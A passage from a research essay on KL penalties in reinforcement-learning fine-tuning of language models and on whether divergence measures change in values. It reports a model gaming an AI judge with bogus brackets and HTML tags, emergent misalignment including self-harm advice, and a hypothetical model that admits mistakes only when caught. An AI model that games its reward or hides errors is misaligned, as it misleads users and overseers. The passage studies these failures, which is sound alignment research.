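For Pythia 1B, none of the constant β values tested matched the resets. Lowering β in stages, so that each stage had the same theoretical optimum as a round of resets, helped but also fell short. A run at β = 0.06 and a run that began at 0.3 and went through five resets got similar scores from the reward model used in training, but the true reward was much higher with resets. Models with similar proxy scores can therefore differ a good deal in quality, and the path of training affects which of them a run reaches.

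Their explanation concerns how sharp the optimum is. At a sharp optimum, a small change to the model's weights makes the reward fall steeply, while at a flat one it makes little difference. They assume that true quality varies smoothly, so two nearly identical answers deserve nearly the same score. If the reward model scores them very differently, it must be wrong about the gap. Suppose a share P of answer pairs are nearly identical, with true rewards that differ by at most G, and the reward model puts them more than K apart, where K is larger than G. Then the reward model's average loss exceeds the best possible loss by at least

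2 ( σ(K) − σ(G) )² P

With K at 2, G at 0.2 and P at 10 percent, the excess is at least 0.02.

In their runs, the gradient spiked after each reset and then shrank once the reward had leveled off. As the gradient shrank, so did the sharpness and the reward model's error on the current answers, so the next round began where the reward model was more accurate. It is therefore important to keep training after the reward stops rising, which takes many more steps.

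The proof treats answers as points in a continuous space, but text is discrete, so the case for flatness rests mainly on experiments. Part of the advantage of resets might also come from the form of the penalty. With the usual penalty, k rounds at β are equivalent to one run at β/k. But Ackermann and colleagues put the penalty in the loss, where GRPO's customary K3 estimate acts like KL(reference || tuned). Under that divergence, two rounds at 0.1 raise the probability of the one-in-10,000 behavior to 0.99, while a single run at 0.05 raises it only to 0.95.

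### The same training with and without a penalty

Ackermann and colleagues then replaced the KL penalty with gradient regularization, which penalizes the squared size of the training gradient and needs no reference model. The software computes the gradient, moves the weights slightly along it, computes it again, and uses the difference to work out how to make the gradient smaller. In one setup, this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating the answers.

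Their experiments also include a controlled comparison of training with and without a KL penalty. They measure instruction following by win rate against reference answers, with GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge, and grade-school mathematics by the percentage of correct answers.

| Task and source of reward | Qwen 2.5 model | Start | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
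| Instructions, reward model | 0.5B | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| Instructions, reward model | 1.5B | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| Instructions, reward model | 3B | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| Mathematics, fixed rule | 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Mathematics, fixed rule | 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Mathematics, AI judge | 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Mathematics, AI judge | 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

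The KL penalty helped whenever a model supplied the reward, but was useless or harmful when a fixed rule supplied it. This largely supports the developers who drop the penalty only for checkable answers. The worst failure was the 1.5B model trained against an AI judge without a penalty, which ended up far worse than it began. In a similar run, Ackermann and colleagues saw the 0.5B model fool the judge with excessive brackets and invented HTML tags, even though the judge had been given the correct answer.

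The comparison with gradient regularization is less secure. The mathematics runs used an untuned β, and gradient regularization had a higher learning rate. Repeats of the whole instruction-following procedure for the 1.5B model, each with a new starting model and reward model, gave win rates of 25 to 39 percent with the KL penalty and 28 to 40 percent with gradient regularization. The starting model and reward model evidently mattered more than the choice between the two methods.

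Removing the penalty isn't always safe, even when the reward can be checked. In *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with PPO on dialogue, scored by a reward model, and on programming, scored by running the code. Without a constraint, the model improved on both tasks and then collapsed, as reward suddenly dropped and divergence spiked. With a fixed KL penalty, training was stable, but the model stopped improving early.

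Their alternative is an anchor that adapts to each answer. The original model corrects only what is wrong with the tuned model's answer, and if the corrected version earns a higher reward, the tuned model trains toward it. The original model should leave a good answer unchanged, so the constraint is weak when the tuned model is doing well, however far it has moved from the original. Reward kept rising on both tasks as the divergence grew. This is good evidence of improvement in programming but much weaker evidence in dialogue, where the rising score came from the same reward model that the training was optimizing.

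### Whether training goes beyond the base model

If training without a fixed anchor can change a model greatly, it might produce abilities that the base model lacked. Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems solved by at least one of k sampled answers. Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that RLVR mostly makes a model more reliable at what it could already do. Their trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had many attempts. NVIDIA's ProRL, a 2025 paper on prolonged training with a KL penalty and resets, reported the opposite for some tasks, including problems that the starting model could not solve even with many attempts.

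The sequel, *Scaling Up RL*, doesn't resolve the dispute because it reports average scores for single attempts, not whether any of many attempts succeeded. Scores rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Some of the puzzle gain came from learning the answer format. The starting model had done badly even on simple arithmetic because it put its answers in a box instead of between the requested tags. In several harder puzzle categories, the trained model often made no meaningful progress, which the researchers attribute to missing skills or background knowledge.

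We would expect this if sampling limits what training can add. Both DAPO and the NVIDIA recipe discard problems on which every sampled answer fails, because they provide nothing to reinforce. With 16 samples, a problem that the model solves once in a thousand attempts is discarded 98 percent of the time.

A small example shows how a base model can overtake its trained version. Suppose a test has two problems.

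| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt on the easy problem | 30% | 95% |
| Success per attempt on the hard problem | 1% | 0.01% |
| Average pass@1 | 15.5% | 47.5% |
| Average pass@256 | 96% | 51% |

The base model does better with 256 attempts because training made the model less likely to solve the hard problem. This is evidence that the trained model has lost some ability, but it doesn't show that it learned nothing from training.

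A base model sometimes overtakes its trained version on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. This result does not support the Bayesian account, although people often think the account predicts it. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the tilted distribution raises the odds of a correct answer on every training prompt where the base model is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so pass@k would rise for every k. A trained model that falls behind its base model on problems like those in training has therefore missed that optimum and become too narrow. Ackermann and colleagues saw a mild version of this on competition mathematics. Without regularization, accuracy in the hardest categories rose from 11.7 to 15.2 percent in 250 steps, then fell to 14.3 percent by step 1,000, while accuracy in the easiest categories ended slightly higher than at step 250.

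Evidence that a trained model solves problems its base model can't is also hard to interpret. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 77 percent chance of failing 256 times in a row. Raising its success rate to one half is a modest reweighting that requires a KL divergence of only 2.8 nats. Allowing many attempts can also overstate the base model's ability. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the correct one 23 percent of the time without any sound reasoning.

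Pass@k therefore measures how much a model's coverage of correct answers has grown or shrunk within a given number of attempts, but not whether a newly reliable solution is a new ability. Training might have combined steps that the base model could already take separately but would almost never have put together, and whether that counts as selection depends on how one defines selection.

### Evidence about preferences and habits

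Most of this research concerns mathematics and programming. The experiments on preferences cover summarization, instruction following, dialogue and helpfulness, and they measure rewards or win rates. None tests whether removing the penalty makes a model less honest or changes its character.

Distance from the reference model may be the wrong thing to control. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested a range of KL penalties while training Pythia 1B to summarize Reddit posts. A larger β kept the model closer to its reference but also limited exploration. The paper's own method, which reduces updates where the reward model seems unreliable, reached the highest true reward at a moderate divergence. The paper's explanation is that a KL penalty controls how far a model moves but not in which direction.

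Gradient regularization also steers training, but only away from sharp errors. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that it could favor an optimum that is flat and wrong, though they did not see this happen. A reward model that scores all forms of flattery too highly might create such an optimum, since small changes in wording would barely change the score. Errors that affect a model's character could easily be flat in this way.

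The closest evidence on habits concerns the language in which models reason. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained purely on rule-based rewards, mixed languages in its answers. The account attributes this to the reward, which did not take language into account, rather than to the lack of a penalty. DeepSeek added supervised and preference-based stages to improve the language of the later R1 model.

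Wang and colleagues measured a similar effect when they took a version of Qwen3-4B-Base that had already been through supervised fine-tuning and trained it with a reward only for correct answers. Given mathematics questions in Japanese, it answered 76 percent correctly but wrote only 0.5 percent of its reasoning steps in Japanese. When they also rewarded reasoning in Japanese, and gradually raised the required share, 97 percent of the steps were in Japanese and 72.5 percent of the answers were correct. The models probably switched to English because they reasoned better in it. If so, training changed a habit that was not part of the reward because the habit affected success. Honesty or caution could drift in the same way during training on difficult tasks if they sometimes make a correct answer less likely. A fixed anchor might slow that drift, as it slowed the switch to a new language, but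 these studies did not test it on such traits.

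## Whether KL divergence measures change in values

The argument that preference training can only select relies on inferring what a model values from a distance between output distributions. Nobody can check that inference without a definition of values that doesn't depend on the distance.

Here, a value is a disposition that shows in a model's behavior across many situations, including ones absent from its training. For example, a model values honesty if it tells the truth even when a lie would be easier, in tasks and roles that no training prompt covered. This definition applies whether or not the model has experiences or wants anything. Values in this sense can be tested, but the test must include prompts that weren't used in training.

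The KL penalty is averaged over the prompts used in training. The average can be small even when the model's behavior changes a lot on a few of those prompts, and it doesn't include situations that never occur in training.

### Three models at the same distance

Suppose the reference model sometimes makes calculation mistakes and admits them half the time, whether or not the user has noticed. In every training prompt, the user has noticed the mistake, and the model is rewarded for admitting it. Three training runs produce the following models.

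| Model | Admits a mistake the user noticed | Admits a mistake nobody noticed | KL on training prompts (nats) | KL on unseen prompts (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| A | 99% | 99% | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| B | 99% | 50% | 0.64 | 0 |
| C | 99% | 1% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

On the training prompts, A, B and C earn the same reward at the same divergence. But A has become more candid in general, B has only learned how to handle complaints, and C confesses only when caught. The training objective does not distinguish between them, so which one training produces depends on how the network generalizes.

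Measuring KL divergence on the unseen prompts would identify B, but it wouldn't separate A from C, because those two are equally far from the reference in opposite directions and KL divergence doesn't measure direction. Telling them apart still requires someone to look at what the models do.

By Pinsker's inequality, a small KL divergence on every prompt that bears on honesty would rule out a large change in the model's honesty. But nobody can list all those prompts, and training measures the divergence on few of them.

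### Narrow training with broad effects

Real networks can generalize from narrow training in surprising ways. In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment when models they had trained to write insecure code also misbehaved on unrelated questions, for example by suggesting self-harm in reply to an everyday question about lifestyle.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, produced the effect in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained copies of the model on 5,400 subtly bad answers from one of four domains: code, law, medicine or security. They asked each copy eight open-ended questions in three formats, and GPT-4o-mini rated the replies for alignment and coherence. A reply counted as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment. The original model gave such replies 0.08 percent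 of the time. The rate was 25 percent after training on bad legal advice and 4 percent after training on flawed code. Even training on good code raised it to 1.3 percent, so some of the damage may come from fine-tuning itself.

The size of the change in a network's weights may be a poor guide to how broadly its behavior changes. Kaczér and colleagues cite Soligo and colleagues (2026), who hold that general misalignment is more stable and requires a smaller change in the weights than misalignment confined to one domain. This claim is about distance between weights, though, and KL divergence can be large even when the weights change little.

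Distance from the training data may predict misaligned behavior better than KL does. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) finds that a situation's distance from the misaligned training data, measured by the similarity of the network's internal activations, strongly predicts how badly models trained on that data behave. KL compares two models, whereas this measure compares a situation with the training data, so it could help researchers decide which unseen situations to test. It is unknown whether the finding holds for reinforcement learning, because the evidence comes only from supervised fine-tuning.

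### A KL term against emergent misalignment

If emergent misalignment is a departure from a well-behaved reference model, a KL penalty should reduce it. Turner, Soligo and colleagues tested this by applying the penalty to prompts unrelated to the narrow training task, which left the model free to learn that task. Kaczér and colleagues applied it to the task's training data, with a coefficient of 0.1. The table gives both groups' results as percentages of misaligned answers.

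| Bad advice about | General questions, no penalty | General questions, KL penalty | Same domain, no penalty | Same domain, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 51.6 | 25.7 |
| Law | 25.3 | 2.2 | 22.7 | 8.7 |
| Medicine | 19.8 | 1.6 | 51.7 | 35.8 |
| Security | 26.3 | 2.0 | 16.8 | 6.6 |

The penalty cut misalignment on general questions by at least 90 percent in all four cases, although it measured divergence only on the training data. Staying near the reference there evidently kept the model near it elsewhere too. This is the best evidence that KL on training prompts can be informative about behavior on other prompts. But the penalty also reduced learning of the narrow training task by 31 to 62 percent, so part of the protection came from learning less. Each figure is from a single run.

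The penalty's drawback was more obvious on harmless tasks. Kaczér and colleagues wrote algebra exercises in which the arithmetic operators had swapped meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30 to 38 percent accuracy on the three swapped versions, while the model with the KL penalty never got above 1 percent. The penalty did no harm on exercises with the usual meanings or on questions about Faroese texts. Accuracy on the Faroese questions rose from zero to 45 percent with the penalty and 42 percent without it. The Faroese answers were passages from the supplied text, to which the reference model may have assigned fairly high probability once it had learned the format. But it would hardly ever give an answer that follows from redefining the plus sign.

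Training can cause a large KL divergence without changing a model's values. The KL penalty blocked learning new meanings for arithmetic symbols more completely than it blocked learning to give bad medical advice, though the symbols' meanings have nothing to do with values.

The version with unrelated prompts had a different weakness. Kaczér and colleagues, discussing work by Soligo and colleagues, report that the penalty suppressed the wider misalignment, but that very little further training without the penalty was enough for it to spread. The model had stayed close to the reference on the prompts where developers were measuring, but it was much easier to change than the reference had been. A KL measurement taken before the further training would not have shown this.

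Kaczér and colleagues got their best overall results by adding ordinary assistant examples equal to 5 percent of the training data. They chose answers that were much less probable under deliberately misaligned models than under the aligned model, and left out refusals. Misalignment on general questions fell to between 0.3 and 1.5 percent, while the models learned the narrow lesson as strongly as they did without any defense. Like KL, the selection score compares the log-probabilities that two models give to the same text. But the method constrains the model on prompts where a change of character would show, rather than on the training prompts. None of the misaligned models used for the selection had trained on the dataset being defended against, so the method doesn't depend on knowing the particular fault in advance.

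Penalizing changes in the network's internal activations worked much worse. At the strength Kaczér and colleagues chose, this penalty left misalignment about the same, at 4 to 27 percent.

### Whether trained-in behavior lasts

A disposition may not count as a value if the next round of training removes it, even if the model showed it in many situations beforehand. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that much of what alignment training adds can be removed this way. They call models elastic, meaning that further fine-tuning tends to return them to the behavior that pretraining produced. In one set of experiments, they trained models toward a desired behavior, such as writing positive film reviews or giving safe answers, and then trained them on examples of the opposite. Scores for the desired behavior fell quickly at first, then much more slowly as the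 models approached their pretrained behavior. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data.

Their explanation treats a language model as a compressor of all its training data. They derive that further training disturbs the model's fit to the alignment data far more than its fit to the rest, possibly by orders of magnitude, because alignment data are a tiny part of the total.

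The experiments support a weaker conclusion than the theory does. Training on the opposite behavior would lower the scores even if the model had no tendency to return to its pretrained state, and learning curves usually show a steep change that levels off. Film-review sentiment is also very different from a value. A stronger test would use later training unrelated to the behavior being measured.

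In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train five models for safety (four Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and one Mistral model). They then fine-tuned each model on school mathematics under a range of settings, without a KL penalty. Safety and helpfulness scores both declined as the models' KL divergence from their safety-trained versions increased. Helpfulness collapsed in all five models at about 0.3 nats per token, or about 60 nats over a 200-token answer.

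Along this path, KL tracked the loss of trained-in behavior well. But longer or more aggressive training increases both the divergence and the damage, so we can't conclude that a given number of nats always comes with the same harm. Helpfulness also collapsed, which suggests that the models were breaking down generally by then rather than acquiring different values. The larger models lost less, which is hard to reconcile with Ji and colleagues' finding that larger models are more elastic. The difference may be due to the kind of later training, since mathematics problems don't directly oppose safe behavior.

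### Equal distance, unequal durability

Sabbaghi and colleagues also provide the clearest evidence against using KL as a measure of how deep a change goes. They wanted safety training whose effects would survive later fine-tuning, so they trained a model π to have a high reward even after the worst change that later training could make within a given KL distance. That worst case has a familiar form:

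Q(y) ∝ π(y) exp( −r(y)/λ )

This is the tilted distribution with the sign of the reward reversed. The strength λ depends on the distance allowed, and a smaller λ means a more pessimistic view of later training. With λ fixed, the new objective replaces the average reward with

−λ ln E_{y~π} [ exp( −r(y)/λ ) ]

and keeps the usual KL penalty toward the reference.

Suppose one model's answers always get a reward of 0.9, while another's get 1 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise. Both average 0.9. With λ at 0.2, the value Sabbaghi and colleagues used for safety, the new objective gives the first model 0.9 and the second only 0.45, because later training could easily make the second model's bad answers more common. The objective therefore favors models whose answers are consistently acceptable.

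For the comparison with ordinary GRPO, β was adjusted so that every model ended near 0.1 nats per token from its reference, and the models had similar safety scores. After the same later training on mathematics or general instructions, the models trained with the new objective kept more of their safety. The Mistral version scored 56.2 percent on the mathematics problems, compared with 55.5 percent for its GRPO counterpart, so the new models hadn't kept their safety simply by learning less. Two models at the same distance from the reference, with much the same behavior, can therefore differ in how much of that behavior they keep after further training.

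Mathematical skill showed the same pattern. Models trained with either objective solved 73 percent of a set of mathematics problems. After training on programming, the GRPO model solved 42 percent of the same problems and the best of the other models solved 64.5 percent, although their programming scores were almost identical.

Divergence still had some effect on durability. When Sabbaghi and colleagues allowed more of it during safety training, within a range that didn't damage helpfulness or variety, the resulting safety held up better because a durable solution was easier to find. They report this for their own objective, so ordinary preference training wouldn't necessarily last longer if developers lowered β.

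### KL and trustworthiness in reasoning models

Few studies measure both KL and behavior related to values in the same models. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) did so for models that developers had trained to reason at length before answering. They compared each with an ordinary instruction-tuned model of the same size. For three models with 1.5 billion parameters, they also estimated KL(reasoning || instruction-tuned) on some of the prompts that tested trustworthiness, which avoids the problem of measuring KL only on training prompts.

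The table shows their results under neutral instructions. Changes are in percentage points, and the ethics results are for short questions without examples.

| | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL on toxicity prompts (nats) | 346 | 474 | 357 |
| Change in toxicity | +11.7 | +28.4 | +11.4 |
| KL on ethics prompts (nats) | 19 | 410 | 27 |
| Change in refusals to judge | +46 | +100 | +50 |
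| Change in stereotyping | +27.0 | −0.4 | +23.0 |

KL predicted some of the changes. On toxicity, the model with the highest divergence also deteriorated most, while the other two were nearly tied in both divergence and deterioration. On ethics questions, the models ranked in the same order by divergence and by increase in refusals. But KL on other prompts did not predict the changes in stereotyping. The supervised model was the furthest from its baseline on every set of prompts where Kini and colleagues measured KL, yet its stereotyping hardly changed, while the other two models became much worse. The study did not measure KL on the stereotyping prompts themselves, where it might have predicted these changes.

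With only three models, a random ordering would match the correct one a sixth of the time. The models also aren't independent, because the reinforcement learning model, DeepScaleR, started from the distilled model in the last column. That probably explains why the two are so alike. Kini and colleagues describe the KL analysis as diagnostic rather than causal.

The sizes of the divergences are also hard to interpret. The toxicity task asked for about 150 words and the ethics task for a one- or two-word verdict, so their totals aren't comparable. The totals also include divergence in the reasoning. As Kini and colleagues point out, a model can have a large total because its reasoning has changed, even if it would answer much as before given the same reasoning. Their trustworthiness scores covered only final answers. Hundreds of nats could therefore arise because the model has started writing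 out intermediate steps, a change that may have little to do with toxicity or ethics.

Instruction tuning turned the base model into an assistant and added much of the refusing and harm-avoiding behavior that this study tests, yet it accounted for only 9 to 23 nats on the same prompts. On questions about the news, that was slightly more than the distance between the instruction-tuned model and the later reinforcement learning or distillation model, despite the paper's claim that reasoning training produces substantially larger drift. On toxicity prompts, it was less than a tenth of that distance. If nats measured change in values, the toxicity result would mean that learning to reason at length changed this model's values far more than becoming an assistant did.

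### How far KL can stand in for values

A KL penalty reduced emergent misalignment on questions it never covered, and models steadily lost safety as they moved away from their safety-trained versions. These results suggest that divergence on one set of prompts helps predict behavior on others, probably because a network uses the same weights for all of them. But KL fails as a proxy for the depth of a change in both directions. The swapped operators required a large divergence without any change in values, and the models that Sabbaghi and colleagues matched for distance differed in how well their safety lasted.

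KL divergence is at least somewhat related to values. Values, as defined here, show in behavior, and a model can't behave differently on a prompt without some divergence on that prompt. The limited results on toxicity and refusals also suggest a relationship.

The evidence best fits treating KL divergence as a proxy for change in values only on the prompts where it is measured. On those prompts, it limits how much the model's behavior can have changed, but it doesn't show the direction of the change or whether it will last. Some information carries over to other prompts, but nobody can yet predict how much in a given case. For the selection argument, this means that the size of the divergence on training prompts is weak evidence about whether a model kept its earlier values or acquired new ones.

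### An experiment that would separate the readings

Researchers could test these readings by training many copies of one reference model and stopping each at a fixed divergence on its training prompts, say 2, 10 or 50 nats per answer. Some copies would learn lessons about character, such as admitting mistakes, and others would learn neutral ones, such as swapped operators. Researchers would need to teach each lesson with both supervised and reinforcement learning, because on-policy sampling may affect what carries over.

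Before training, the researchers would choose a set of unseen situations that test honesty and similar traits, including some where dishonesty would be advantageous. After training, they would measure behavior and KL in those situations, separately for final answers and reasoning. They would then give every copy the same harmless additional training and measure behavior again.

| Reading | Expected result |
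|---|---|
| KL is a fair proxy for depth | Divergence on the training prompts predicts how much conduct changes elsewhere and how well the change lasts, whatever the lesson or method |
| KL is a proxy only where measured | Copies matched on the training prompts differ widely elsewhere, and divergence on the unseen prompts predicts the size of those differences |
| KL is unrelated to values | Divergence on the unseen prompts mostly reflects wording and doesn't predict conduct there either |

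Each existing study covers part of this design. Sabbaghi and colleagues matched their models for distance but measured only safety and mathematical skill. Kini and colleagues tested many traits, but the distances of their models varied widely.
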